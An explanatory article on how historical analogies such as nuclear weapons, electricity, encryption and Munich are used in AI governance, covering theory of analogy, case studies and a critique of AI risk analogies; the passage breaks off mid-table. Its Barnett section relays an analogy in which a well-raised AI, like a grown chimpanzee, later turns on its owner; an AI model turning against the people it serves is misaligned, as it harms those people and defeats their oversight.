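# Historical analogies in AI strategy and policy

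## What is an analogy, and which ones are used in arguments about AI?

A historical analogy in AI policy compares artificial intelligence (AI) with an earlier technology, event or institution to draw a lesson about what AI will do or how governments should treat it. Common choices include nuclear weapons, the space race, electricity and biotechnology. Some of these comparisons are only remarks in speeches, while others have grown into proposals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists calls for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; a government effort modelled on the Manhattan Project; and a shared research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

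### The parts of an analogy

An analogy is an inference that two things alike in some respects will be alike in a further one. The source case is the familiar thing that the lesson comes from, and the target is the new situation that the lesson is applied to. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, give the example of explaining an electric circuit as a plumbing system, where plumbing is the source case and the circuit is the target. A source case doesn't have to be a technology. For *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, one of whom recalled asking "Who else has done this?" when looking for models in other states.

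The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out an argument by analogy in three steps. A source S and a target T share certain known features. S has a further feature, Q. Therefore T also has Q, or a similar feature, Q*. The premises can be true and the conclusion false, so the argument gives its conclusion only some support.

The philosopher Mary Hesse wrote arguments from analogy as two-column tables, and the method works for arguments about AI. For example, someone might argue that governments should regulate AI companies as public utilities because they came to regulate electricity that way.

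| | Electricity (source case) | AI (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | Almost every industry uses it | Almost every industry can use it |
| Shared feature | Factories gave up their own generators and bought power from central plants | Firms rent AI from large cloud providers and own no hardware |
| Inferred feature | Governments regulate the grid as a natural monopoly (a market that one supplier serves most cheaply) | Governments should regulate AI providers in the same way |
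| Known difference | It needed a new network of wires to every building | It travels over existing data networks |
| Known difference | Every unit of current is the same | Two models can answer one question differently |

The economist John Maynard Keynes called the shared features the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. He used the term neutral analogy for features of the source case that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. There are many of these when a technology is still changing. For example, AI may or may not end up with one dominant supplier, as a local grid does. Laying two cases side by side is also useful because people notice differences between matching parts more easily once they have matched them, as Gentner (2025) describes from psychology experiments in *Analogy*. The table doesn't show which features led to utility regulation, so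 it leaves open whether the likeness is structural (in the causes) or only on the surface.

Analogies vary widely in how much they support their conclusions. Engineers once predicted the stresses in a planned structure by running water through pipes, which worked because the same equations govern both. A much weaker analogy comes from the philosopher Thomas Reid, who observed in 1785 that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that they too held life. According to the Stanford entry, calling such a conclusion plausible can mean either that it has become more probable or merely that it is worth investigating. In AI policy, for example, citing electricity as a reason to look into utility regulation is a much weaker claim than citing it as a reason to adopt such regulation.

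### Metaphors and generalisations

A metaphor describes one thing in the words of another and need not state a conclusion. "The AI race" is a metaphor, but it becomes an analogy when somebody concludes from it that a government must spend more or regulate less. A critic can then ask for the premises. According to Stone's *Narrative Frames* (2026), which draws on linguistics, a metaphor has effects even without a stated conclusion because it highlights some aspects of its subject and hides others. In Stone's example, talk of a race emphasises speed over safety.

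A generalisation draws on many cases, while an analogy usually draws on one. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) finds that broadband internet, cloud computing, mobile devices and social media all took longer to deploy than technologists had predicted and then had wider effects. Applying this finding to AI treats AI as another member of the same class. A critic can then ask how the class was chosen and count the exceptions, neither of which is possible with a single source case. The sample here is thin, and it leaves out technologies that never spread. Some arguments fall in between, with more cases than an analogy usually has but too few for a statistic. For example, *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) reviews a book by Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, that uses three technological turning points, including the space race, to argue that citizens of democracies can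 shape AI.

John Stuart Mill tried to justify arguments by analogy by treating the features of two things as a sample. If the two agree in nine of ten known properties, he thought, the chance that they agree in the next one is 0.9. The Stanford entry gives two objections. First, there is no fixed list of properties, so the ratio depends on how one counts them. Counting "almost every industry uses it" as twenty properties, one per industry, would make AI look far more like electricity. Second, the sample isn't random, because an advocate of the analogy picks the similarities and an opponent picks the differences.

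### Fifty-five comparisons for AI

The widest survey of AI comparisons is the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 literature review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. It covers 55 comparisons and uses "analogy" and "metaphor" almost interchangeably, so it includes many that are not three-step arguments. Maas sorts them into five categories by the aspect of AI each one focuses on.

| Category | Example | What it brings to policymakers' attention |
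|---|---|---|
| Essence: what AI is | Black box | Opacity, and the difficulty of holding anyone to account |
| Operation: how AI works | Stochastic parrot, a system that repeats patterns of words without understanding them | Bias, and limits to what the technology can do |
| Relation: how people relate to AI | Animal | Who is liable for its acts, and whether it deserves protection |
| Function: how people use AI | The new electricity | Use across sectors, and effects on inequality |
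| Impact: side effects of AI | Pollutant of society | The declining quality of online information |

A minority of the 55 analogies are historical. Most of these are in Maas's function category, which includes nuclear weapons, electricity and a fourth industrial revolution. The public uses even more analogies. *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, describes a study by Cheng and colleagues, who collected more than 12,000 metaphors from a representative sample of Americans over twelve months. During that time, people came to describe AI in warmer and more human terms but saw it as less competent, even though the systems were improving.

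Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads through most of the economy, improves over time and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. People who compare AI to electricity or steam usually do so because they see AI as general-purpose too. Hatz reports that people often object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons for the same reason, since nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device.

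Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. Writers on AI safety use the term for models that might have dangerous capabilities. Maas lists "frontier" as a metaphor that suggests danger, opportunity, and perhaps a territory without law. He also warns that courts in many countries read the terms in a statute by their ordinary meaning, which for "frontier AI" may differ from what experts meant.

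Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. Chips are physical goods with a traceable supply chain, so several of the writers Hatz reviews compare controlling them to controlling fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb. Maas points to earlier rules about computing power, the American export controls of the 1990s, which set thresholds for "high-performance computers" without allowing for advances in the technology.

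### Where a comparison can affect policy

Maas argues that comparisons influence policy at five stages. The first comes well before any official is involved, when engineers and investors are deciding what to build. The phrase "computer on wheels", for example, is said to have kept engineers interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its EV1. The second stage is research into a technology's effects. Likening software code to legal text drew legal scholars into the study of code. The third is agenda-setting, which determines which problems get official attention. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines had some success by emphasizing the injuries these weapons cause, but the same approach did less for the campaign against "killer robots".

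Once a problem is on the agenda, the words used to describe it affect which policy tools look suitable. Officials who call AI a product will tend to turn to product-safety law. The American military called the internet "cyberspace", then treated it as a domain of conflict like land or sea and set up a Cyber Command. The last stage is legislation and the courts, where lawmakers and judges routinely extend old rules to new things by analogy, which is often easier than writing new rules.

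Most of this evidence consists of single episodes that other scholars have interpreted, and the people involved had motives unrelated to the comparisons. General Motors' engineers had to consider their careers as well as slogans, and the American military had reasons to want a larger role in cybersecurity regardless of how people described the internet. The episodes make it credible that comparisons matter at each stage, but they are poor evidence of how much.

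Changing the analogy changes which choices seem available. For example, data, the raw material of most AI systems, can be compared to oil or to sunlight. Both comparisons start from the observation that data is valuable and that a modern economy runs on it. If data is the new oil, it belongs to whoever extracts it, and states will compete for it; the question of where it came from hardly arises. If data is like sunlight, it is a public resource that people ought to pool for the common good, and individual claims to privacy seem less important.

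Liability for chatbots depends on a similar choice of analogy. Section 230 of the American Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from liability for what their users post. If a court regards a chatbot as a kind of search engine, its maker could claim some of that protection. If the court decides that the chatbot creates content, the company would be liable for its false or unlawful statements, and many chatbots would become much less profitable. In copyright suits against the makers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, the plaintiffs called the systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of artists' work. Critics of the suits replied that such a system is more like an art inspector who measures every picture and keeps none of them. Taking measurements probably doesn't infringe copyright, though making a collage may.

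Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, apply the same logic to whole bodies of law. Treating AI as a platform, like social media, leads to rules on content and personal data. Treating it as a general-purpose technology leads regulators to ask what each system is for, and the European Union's AI Act accordingly sorts systems into tiers of risk by use. Comparing AI to critical infrastructure, such as nuclear plants and aviation, leads to proposals for testing before release and incident reporting afterwards. Comparing it to an industrial revolution leads to subsidies for chips and a search for talent. But tracing a law to a single analogy is a matter of interpretation. Hatz connects the AI Act with risk management in product-safety law, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues themselves find the product, infrastructure and intermediary analogies in it.

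### What people use analogies for

The analogy "AI is the new electricity" can serve at least four purposes. A teacher may use it to describe AI to a newcomer as a technology with uses nearly everywhere. An economist may use it to predict, for instance, that productivity will rise only after firms reorganise. A regulator may use it to prescribe a policy, such as regulating AI under utility law. A minister who wants money for data centres may use it to persuade, perhaps while appearing to describe. The standard of proof depends on the purpose. A description can hold despite many differences between the cases. A prediction fails if whatever produced the outcome in the source case is missing from the target case. A prescription must meet the same condition, and it also needs some agreement that the earlier outcome was good.

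A fifth purpose is to widen the range of options people will consider. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI and found that authors often used the comparison in ways that did not require the two cases to be closely alike. It gave them warnings and a vocabulary for strategic problems. It also made ambitious proposals respectable, since governments had once taken equally ambitious ones seriously. On this view, a nuclear policy that would plainly fail for AI can still be instructive, because working out why it would fail teaches us something about AI.

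Widening has a drawback, and *The Power of Analogies for Imagining and Governing Emerging Technologies* (Schwarz-Plaschg, 2018) gives the fullest account of it. The paper argues that analogies both open up the imagination and restrict it. It draws its material from nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at a scale of 1 to 100 nanometres, which was debated publicly in the 2000s much as AI is now.

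Participants in an Austrian discussion group on food made with nanotechnology compared it to nuclear energy, asbestos, medicine, functional food, mobile phones and X-rays, and they returned to genetically modified (GM) food five times. Each comparison raised a different issue, such as mistrust of experts or long-term harm. Participants also used GM food to make different points: that only producers would benefit, that labels put consumers off, that labelling rules have gaps, and that the public can refuse a technology outright. Schwarz-Plaschg concludes that the disagreement between such comparisons is useful, because a complicated technology has more sides than any one comparison can cover.

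The asbestos analogy shows how a comparison can restrict debate. Carbon nanotubes look like asbestos fibres, and leading scientists used the resemblance to win funding for research into whether nanoparticles are toxic. The research was a sensible precaution, but the analogy also steered debate towards harms that toxicologists can measure and away from who would benefit and what sort of innovation people wanted. The GM food analogy shows that people can draw different lessons from the same event. European policymakers saw the public revolt against GM crops as a failure to avoid repeating and funded public engagement programmes, but many people who attended the meetings remembered the revolt as a success.

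Schwarz-Plaschg argues that these analogies have had consequences, including research programmes worth millions. Her cases show that the comparisons and the funding appeared together, but not that the funding depended on the comparisons. Her explanation of why some analogies catch on is better supported. She argues that their success has little to do with their logic and depends on the speaker's standing and on whether the audience already knows the source case and agrees on what it meant.

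She advises using several analogies, looking as hard for differences as for similarities, and asking what each speaker stands to gain. A 2012 panel in Vienna shows why. The moderator asked whether the fascination with nanotechnology resembled the old fascination with radioactivity. The industry representative called the analogy misleading, while two students thought it fair. Another student then raised thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, as a warning about poorly tested products. The politician on the panel called it "a great example" because regulators had learned so much from it.

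## What separates an abstract analogy from one tied to a specific problem?

An abstract analogy, such as "AI is like nuclear weapons", compares AI as a whole to another technology or event without reference to a particular decision. Someone can agree with it and still not know what to do, because nuclear history includes an arms race, a test ban, an inspection agency and a power industry, and each suggests a different policy. With an analogy tied to a specific problem, the analyst starts from a decision, such as whether the United States should share a safety technique with China, and looks at what settled a similar decision in the past.

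*Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an argument of this kind that compares AI to cigarettes. AI may do more harm than good, as cigarettes do, and governments regulate cigarettes, so they should regulate AI. The argument works only if AI and cigarettes are similar enough "in the relevant ways", and the claim that AI is like cigarettes doesn't specify those ways.

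### Likeness between cases and causes within them

Mary Hesse sets out an analogy in a two-column table, with the source case in one column and the target in the other. Horizontal relations link a feature of the source to its counterpart in the target. Vertical relations link the features of one case to its outcome. In the comparison of AI with electricity, "almost every industry uses it" is a horizontal relation. The claim that governments regulated the grid because a second set of wires would have been wasteful is a vertical one.

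Hesse argued in 1966 that the vertical relations must be causal, or at least that people must have grounds to presume they are. Carroll and Sørensen (2024), in *Strategy Theory Using Analogy*, point out that her standard of evidence was low. She asked for "a tendency of co-occurrence" in the source case and no strong reason to deny that the same sort of cause could operate in the target. The person making the argument doesn't have to know the exact cause.

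One of Hesse's examples is the question of whether there is life on the moon. Earth and the moon are both spheres, but only Earth has an atmosphere. Counting features doesn't settle the question, because there is one similarity and one difference. Most people conclude that the moon is lifeless because they believe that life needs an atmosphere and that a planet's shape is irrelevant. Their conclusion depends on this belief about causes, which is worth stating openly because it could be wrong.

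Psychologists studying how people understand comparisons reached a similar view. Dedre Gentner's 1983 paper *Structure-Mapping* treats knowledge of a subject as a network of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. An analogy carries over the relations and can ignore the attributes. For example, 3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4 because the second number in each pair is double the first. The pair 200 and 400 would work just as well, even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. In more recent work, Gentner adds that people prefer to match systems of connected relations, especially causal ones, over isolated similarities.

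In spring 2023 a memo, reportedly leaked from Google, argued that open-source models threatened the business of Google and OpenAI. One news site compared OpenAI's GPT-4 to a Walmart and open-source AI to a fruit stand in its car park. Software has almost no attributes in common with fruit, but Carroll and Sørensen suggest that the comparison is about a relation in which a small seller benefits from a large one's investment and offers something more specialised. A critic can then ask whether open-source developers do benefit from the large companies' spending, and whether specialised models are better.

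Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on analogy, turns these ideas into a two-part test. The source case must show a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it. The utility analogy passes the first part because the high cost of duplicate wires gave the local supplier a monopoly. It is weaker on the second because AI companies deliver their services over existing networks. A defender could reply that training a frontier model is also a large upfront cost. That may be right, but the argument then depends on training costs, and the defender needs figures for them.

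Bartha's test still leaves room for judgement. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formula separates good analogies from bad ones. Whether a connection could hold in the target depends on facts about the target, so whoever applies the test has to know the subject.

### Taking a strategic analogy apart

Carroll and Sørensen apply this reasoning to business, where executives often copy a strategy from a company in another industry. Their main example is Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers. Its founders pitched it to investors as "Tripadvisor for jobs". Carroll and Sørensen begin by breaking the slogan into specific similarities. Both sites offer hard-to-find information, give free access, rely on users' reviews, combine ratings with detailed comments, collect data on users and earn money from advertising and referrals.

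That list contains only similarities, which is expected from people raising money. Carroll and Sørensen add three differences. Glassdoor's readers are looking for a job rather than a trip. A bad job can do lasting harm, while a bad hotel spoils a few days. Tourists complain freely in public, but employees may be reluctant to. The two lists don't settle whether Glassdoor will succeed, because nobody has said which similarities and differences matter.

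To find out, the paper recommends starting from the conclusion and asking why Tripadvisor succeeded. One explanation is that many travellers write reviews for free, so the site gets varied and believable assessments at a much lower cost than the Michelin Guide, which pays inspectors. This could work for Glassdoor too, since many people have employers to review. The reluctance of employees now looks more important than the difference between tourists and job-seekers, because it threatens the supply of honest reviews.

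A second explanation is that Tripadvisor earns much of its revenue by auctioning advertisements to hotels and travel agents. Employers might advertise on Glassdoor, but vacancies come up less often than empty hotel rooms and vary more, so auctions may not work as well. The comparison therefore supports a fairly confident prediction about Glassdoor's ability to attract readers and a weaker one about its revenue. Asking whether Glassdoor is "really like" Tripadvisor would have hidden this difference.

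Analogies can also fail at this stage if the similarities are real but don't explain the earlier success. Facebook and Intel are both huge, dominate their markets and invest heavily in technology. But Carroll and Sørensen attribute Intel's success mainly to the enormous fixed costs of designing and making chips, and to technical standards that tied customers to its products. Facebook started in a dormitory, and its users stay because their friends are there, so the similarities don't show that it will succeed for the same reasons as Intel.

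Executives usually choose a success as their source case, which makes the target look promising before anyone has examined it. Carroll and Sørensen suggest also trying a source case that failed and checking whether the target matches it equally well. Their paper explains the method with worked examples but doesn't test whether companies that use it make better decisions. Governments also have more goals than companies and face military rivals. The same reasoning still applies to them, because a minister who copies a past policy is also betting that the cause of its success is still present.

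### The problem-specific form

For AI policy, the same reasoning gives a comparison with five steps.

1. Name the decision and who will make it.
2. State the mechanism that produced the outcome in the source case.
3. List the conditions that the mechanism needed.
4. Check each condition against what is known about AI.
5. State only the conclusion that survives the checks.

The fourth step requires evidence about AI, which historical knowledge can't replace. The fifth step usually yields a narrower result than the speaker hoped for, and sometimes none. A source case can also pass this test for one decision and fail it for another, so ranking past technologies by their overall likeness to AI is of little use.

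These steps apply to analogies that someone offers as a reason for a decision. Other uses don't need a close likeness, as Hatz found for nuclear history.

### A worked example: sharing safety technology with a rival

Some decisions in nuclear history bear on whether rivals can share safety technology, but just calling AI "like nuclear weapons" doesn't answer that question. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines such decisions in American assistance with nuclear safety and security to the Soviet Union, Russia and China.

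The best-known technology in the study is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, partly because it kept many weapons in Europe, where allied troops or a rogue officer might have seized one. It also stood to benefit from Soviet locks, since a Soviet officer acting without orders could have started a nuclear war. American officials told the Soviets about the locks and the thinking behind them but kept the detailed designs secret. The early devices were simple enough that the general idea was useful to Soviet engineers.

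After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, American help to Russia went much further. American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together for years on guarding and tracking nuclear material and moving warheads safely. China received less help. When Chinese specialists asked about permissive action links in the 1990s, the American government declined to share them. By then these locks were more complex and sat deep inside the warhead, so a useful explanation could have revealed secrets of American weapon design.

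Ding explains the pattern by technical complexity and trust. One country can pass on a simple technology with a short description, and the two sides hardly need to trust each other. A complex technology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by working together and can't fully write down. Sharing it takes long contact between specialists, and secrets can leak at every meeting. Governments are more willing to accept that risk when the specialists already know and trust each other. American and Russian laboratories built such relationships in the 1990s. American and Chinese laboratories had barely begun their exchanges when a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing warhead designs, and the exchanges soon ended.

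A lack of Chinese interest is an unlikely explanation. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety that was "eager to learn". But trust wasn't all that separated the Chinese case from the Russian one. In the 1990s American officials feared that thieves would steal poorly guarded Russian weapons, which gave them an urgent reason to help Russia that they didn't have with China. With so few cases, nobody can say how much of the difference came from trust and how much from fear.

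Suppose the American government has to decide whether to let AI companies share safety techniques with Chinese developers. A state can help a rival avoid accidents that would hurt both, but in the past this has required several conditions.

| Condition in the nuclear case | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| An accident or unauthorised use on one side could hurt the other | Yes for some dangers, such as criminals stealing a model that helps with cyberattacks; less clearly for harms that stay in one country |
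| The technique adds little to the rival's power | Plausible for ways of guarding a model against theft; often false for methods that make a model follow instructions, since these also make it more useful |
| A general description is useful without the secret details | Yes for many methods of testing models; no where the method depends on a company's own code |
| For complex techniques, specialists on both sides trust each other | Doubtful between the United States and China |
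| The government controls the technology | Mostly no, since private companies develop it |

Even the nuclear channel between China and the United States is now weak. According to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, the two countries jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject. Experts from both countries still met at the centre for unofficial talks in July 2026.

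The comparison with nuclear history supports only limited conclusions. The United States could describe simple safety techniques to China without waiting for relations to improve, provided that the techniques don't make models more capable. Sharing complex techniques would require contacts between specialists that take years to build, so a government that might want to share them later has a reason to start now. AI companies would also have to take part, whereas weapons laboratories did so routinely under government contract. Nuclear history gives no support for sharing methods that improve both safety and capability, and it isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is.

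### Four models of governance, each with its conditions

History can also support conditional advice, in which how best to govern AI depends on the features AI turns out to have. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, takes this approach. It compares four technologies that people had already proposed as models for governing AI. In the table, "dual use" means that a technology has both civilian and military uses.

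| Technology | Is it a danger to safety or security? | Is it dual use? | Is it hard for newcomers to develop? | Can governments control its physical parts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer favours the nuclear model if AI poses serious and widespread risks, requires substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. An international agency might then make sense, provided other countries could benefit from AI without building their own research programmes. Rivals would also have to agree that the danger is real. In 2024, Vermeer thought descriptions of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour that had made the nuclear danger clear to policymakers.

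If AI poses little risk, the internet is a better model. The American government paid for much of the early research and was an important early customer, but it left the design to engineers, who circulated proposals openly and settled standards by consensus. In 1995 it privatised the main publicly funded network. This approach worked partly because nobody at the start saw the internet as a threat to life or national security. It also left the government with less control. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a private standards body, once refused an official request to change its protocols to make it easier for investigators to intercept communications.

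The hardest case is AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop. For this case, Vermeer leans towards the analogy of genetic engineering, where scientists and trusted bodies such as the American National Academies agreed on rules for risky research, including a temporary moratorium in the 1970s. Encryption is a warning against trying to impose strict controls instead.

Much therefore depends on hardware. As long as dangerous models need large numbers of specialised chips, governments have something physical to monitor. Vermeer warns that control through hardware may become impossible if developers can eventually build dangerous models on general-purpose computers. Different forms of governance could also suit different parts of AI at the same time, with inspections for the largest training projects and professional norms for small ones.

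This is much more useful than an overall verdict on what AI is like, because new facts about AI can change the advice. But the evidence is thin. Four cases can't show that these four features made governance succeed or fail, and some entries in the table depend on the date. For example, the internet poses obvious security risks today. Vermeer's label for genetic engineering describes 1970s policy and deliberately leaves out biological weapons.

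### What happened with encryption

Before the 1970s, encryption belonged almost entirely to governments. Then computers and communications improved, businesses began to need secure messages, and academics invented public key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications for the American government, feared it would lose access to them.

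Vermeer describes how the NSA first tried and failed to make the National Science Foundation stop funding cryptography research. It then warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that a conference on cryptography would violate arms export rules. The press portrayed the agency as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA changed course and joined the Foundation and a body representing universities in talks with academics. Both sides accepted that some security review of research was legitimate and agreed on limits to it.

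Agreement broke down over the next two decades. The government classed encryption products as munitions and barred companies from exporting strong ones. It made exceptions for products with key escrow, which keeps a spare key for authorised requests. Meanwhile, banks, hospitals and online shops came to need strong encryption. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. New legislation and court cases about free speech weakened the controls, and within a few years the government had dismantled most of them.

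Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But determined users, probably the ones who worried the security agencies most, obtained it anyway. There is some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. The rules also led engineers to build a weak "export-grade" option into technical standards, which caused security flaws that were still coming to light in 2015 and 2023. The NSA lost much of the trust it had won in 1979.

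Vermeer concludes that governance lasts only while government and industry agree on its purpose. A simpler explanation also fits the history. Few companies needed encryption in 1979, so accepting a review was a small burden, but it had become a large one by the 1990s. If so, better consultation might have delayed the conflict without preventing it.

The encryption case is most relevant to whether a government should restrict the spread of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it. Encryption controls failed because people could easily copy software, foreign companies could write their own, American industry needed to sell it, and the Constitution protects speech. Published weights are just as easy to copy, so attempts to recall them would probably fail too. But foreign companies would find it harder to build their own frontier models, because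 training one takes a huge amount of compute, whereas a good programmer could write encryption software from a published paper. The encryption case is therefore a strong argument against trying to control weights that are already public, a weaker one against keeping unreleased weights secret, and a poor one against controlling chips, which are physical goods.

### Should people stop using analogies?

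Some critics would rather drop analogies and reason about AI directly. *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Barnett, 2024) collects ten examples from discussions of AI risk, including comparisons of AI to aliens, octopuses, an engineered virus and a sorcerer's apprentice. Barnett objects that people learn almost nothing from such comparisons about how real AI systems behave, yet come away with the impression of a detailed model, which can happen even when the speaker didn't mean to offer one.

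Barnett also complains that people choose their analogies selectively. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra once relayed a comparison between training AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and still attack its owner as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee analogy shows that a well-raised AI could be dangerous, but it doesn't show that this is likely. A retriever analogy would have made the opposite outcome feel natural with no more evidence.

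Barnett accepts analogies used to explain an idea or convey a picture. He also accepts past cases as evidence if someone searches for all the relevant ones and works out how often each outcome occurred. Otherwise, he wants arguments about AI itself.

The researcher David Manheim replied under the post that this alternative is less direct than it looks, because the AI systems in dispute don't exist yet and can't be observed. Barnett had offered his own expectations as a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", which Manheim called "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". The extrapolation assumes, without a stated reason, that the future will resemble the recent past in the ways that matter. An explicit analogy at least lets people see what to challenge. Barnett himself describes AIs as "born directly into our society", which makes them sound rather like children, though he says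 the passage is meant as an evocative picture and not an argument.

Formal models also draw on history. To predict how long export controls on chips would hold back a rival, for example, an analyst needs to estimate how quickly a country can build its own chip industry, and the obvious source is the history of countries that have tried. The analyst still has to judge whether those countries are comparable. But a model, unlike a slogan, makes the assumption visible, so the analyst can change it and see how much the answer moves.

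Barnett's criticism is strongest against abstract analogies, especially vivid ones that have no mechanism. It is weaker against problem-specific comparisons, whose causal claims are explicit and checked against facts about AI. These comparisons are close to the direct arguments he asks for, except that some of their assumptions come from history. Another commenter, Chris Leong, suggested always pairing an analogy with a plausible alternative and explaining why one fits better, which would address the problem with the chimpanzee and retriever analogies.

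Selection is harder to deal with when there are few cases. A study of every time a nuclear power considered helping a rival secure its weapons would contain only a handful of decisions, and the United States made most of the ones historians know about. Nobody can calculate a useful frequency from that. An analyst can still report the cases that went the other way, as Ding does with China, and explain what was different about them.

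## How have national security decision-makers reasoned from history?

Most research on how officials reason from history deals with American decisions about war, which leave large archives. Ernest May, a historian at Harvard, shaped this research with *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973). He argued that beliefs about history often influence foreign policymakers, who usually use history badly. When they want an analogy, he wrote, they "seize upon the first that comes to mind" without looking for others or asking how it might mislead them (quoted in Mumford's *Parallels, prescience and the past*, 2015). RealClearWorld's *What If We Are Wrong?* (2021), an essay on rereading May's book, calls this fighting the last war, since the analogy is usually a recent event.

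One of May's cases is President Truman's decision to fight in Korea in 1950. His government had judged that the Korean peninsula mattered little to American security. When North Korea invaded the South, Truman likened the attack to those of Japan, Italy and Germany in the 1930s and reversed that judgement. Korea's military value had not changed, but he now expected doing nothing to be more harmful, because in the 1930s one unopposed attack had led to another.

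*Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) gives examples of decision-makers overcorrecting from one historical lesson to the next. British and French leaders in the 1930s believed that overreaction and rigid diplomacy had caused the First World War, so they conciliated Germany, and at Munich in 1938 they let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia. After 1945 the lesson became "no more Munichs". When General MacArthur's superiors warned him that China might enter the Korean War if his troops went too far north, he protested that stopping short of the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, would be appeasement. China did enter the war, and officials remembered this when they made decisions about Vietnam fifteen years later.

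### Why a few events supply most of the lessons

*Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, names four influences on which events people learn from: whether they lived through the event, whether it came early in their adult life, whether it had large consequences for them or their country, and whether they know enough other history to see alternatives. None of these concerns how closely the event resembles the problem at hand. In an extreme example, Woodrow Wilson feared early in the First World War that disputes at sea would lead to war with Britain, because James Madison, the only other Princeton man to become president, had fought the British in 1812.

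Mumford adds events that everyone knows by reputation, whatever their age, most obviously Munich. Opponents cited Munich again in 2025, when President Trump proposed that Ukraine give up territory for peace with Russia. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) points out, however, that few people who mention the agreement know it in detail.

Jervis also thought that people pay more attention to what happened than to why. They remember that appeasement failed but forget the circumstances, so they lose the causal relations that Mary Hesse wanted an analogy to rest on. An earlier article by Jervis helps explain why such lessons survive contrary evidence. Decision-makers tend to fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous, as reports from a distant war often are.

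A decision-maker's personal experience predicts which historical event they will think of better than it predicts what they will conclude from it. Anthony Eden had judged Hitler more accurately than most British politicians in the 1930s. As prime minister in 1956, he wrote to President Eisenhower that he saw the Egyptian leader Gamal Abdel Nasser's seizure of the Suez Canal as the first step in a campaign like Hitler's. Eisenhower had commanded the armies that defeated Hitler in western Europe, but he rejected the comparison. His government worried more about British and French imperial ambitions, and it forced both countries to withdraw from Egypt.

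### Khong's six tasks

Khong turned these observations into a framework that he calls analogical explanation. An analogy, in this account, helps a policymaker with six diagnostic tasks:

1. defining what kind of situation this is
2. assessing the stakes
3. finding a possible response
4. predicting whether each option would succeed
5. judging whether each option is morally right
6. identifying the dangers of each option

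Officials may do all this very quickly. An official who calls a dictator "another Hitler" has already classified the situation, raised the stakes and ruled out concessions.

Khong claims that these tasks help explain which option officials choose, a stronger claim than that officials often mention history. To test this, a researcher works out what an analogy implied on each of the six points, lists the options that were open, and sees whether the analogy favours the chosen option over the others. Khong calls this a congruence procedure. He combined it with records of private meetings, counts of the analogies officials used about Vietnam in public and in private between 1950 and 1966, and interviews with twelve of the people involved.

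### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu in 1965

In July 1965, South Vietnam's government was losing to communist guerrillas backed by North Vietnam. The United States was already bombing the North and had combat troops fighting in the South. On 21 July, President Johnson and his advisers discussed whether to commit 100,000 troops. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, argued against it. The national security adviser, the secretary of state and the secretary of defence each attacked his case. Then Henry Cabot Lodge, whom Khong describes as the ambassador to South Vietnam, said he saw a greater risk of a third world war if the United States stayed out, and asked, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?"

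Lodge's remark is a complete argument by analogy. Western indolence had led to appeasement at Munich, and appeasement had led to a world war. Indolence over Vietnam would also be appeasement, so it would lead to another world war.

Analogies to Korea and Dien Bien Phu also mattered in the debate. In Korea, American troops had saved a non-communist South from a communist North but had ended up at war with China. In the valley of Dien Bien Phu, Vietnamese forces besieged and defeated a French garrison in 1954, ending France's attempt to keep its colony. The table gives the main implications that Khong and the officials drew from each case.

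| Task | Korea | Munich | Dien Bien Phu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | A communist North is attacking its southern neighbour | An aggressor is testing whether anyone will resist | A foreign army is fighting a nationalist movement |
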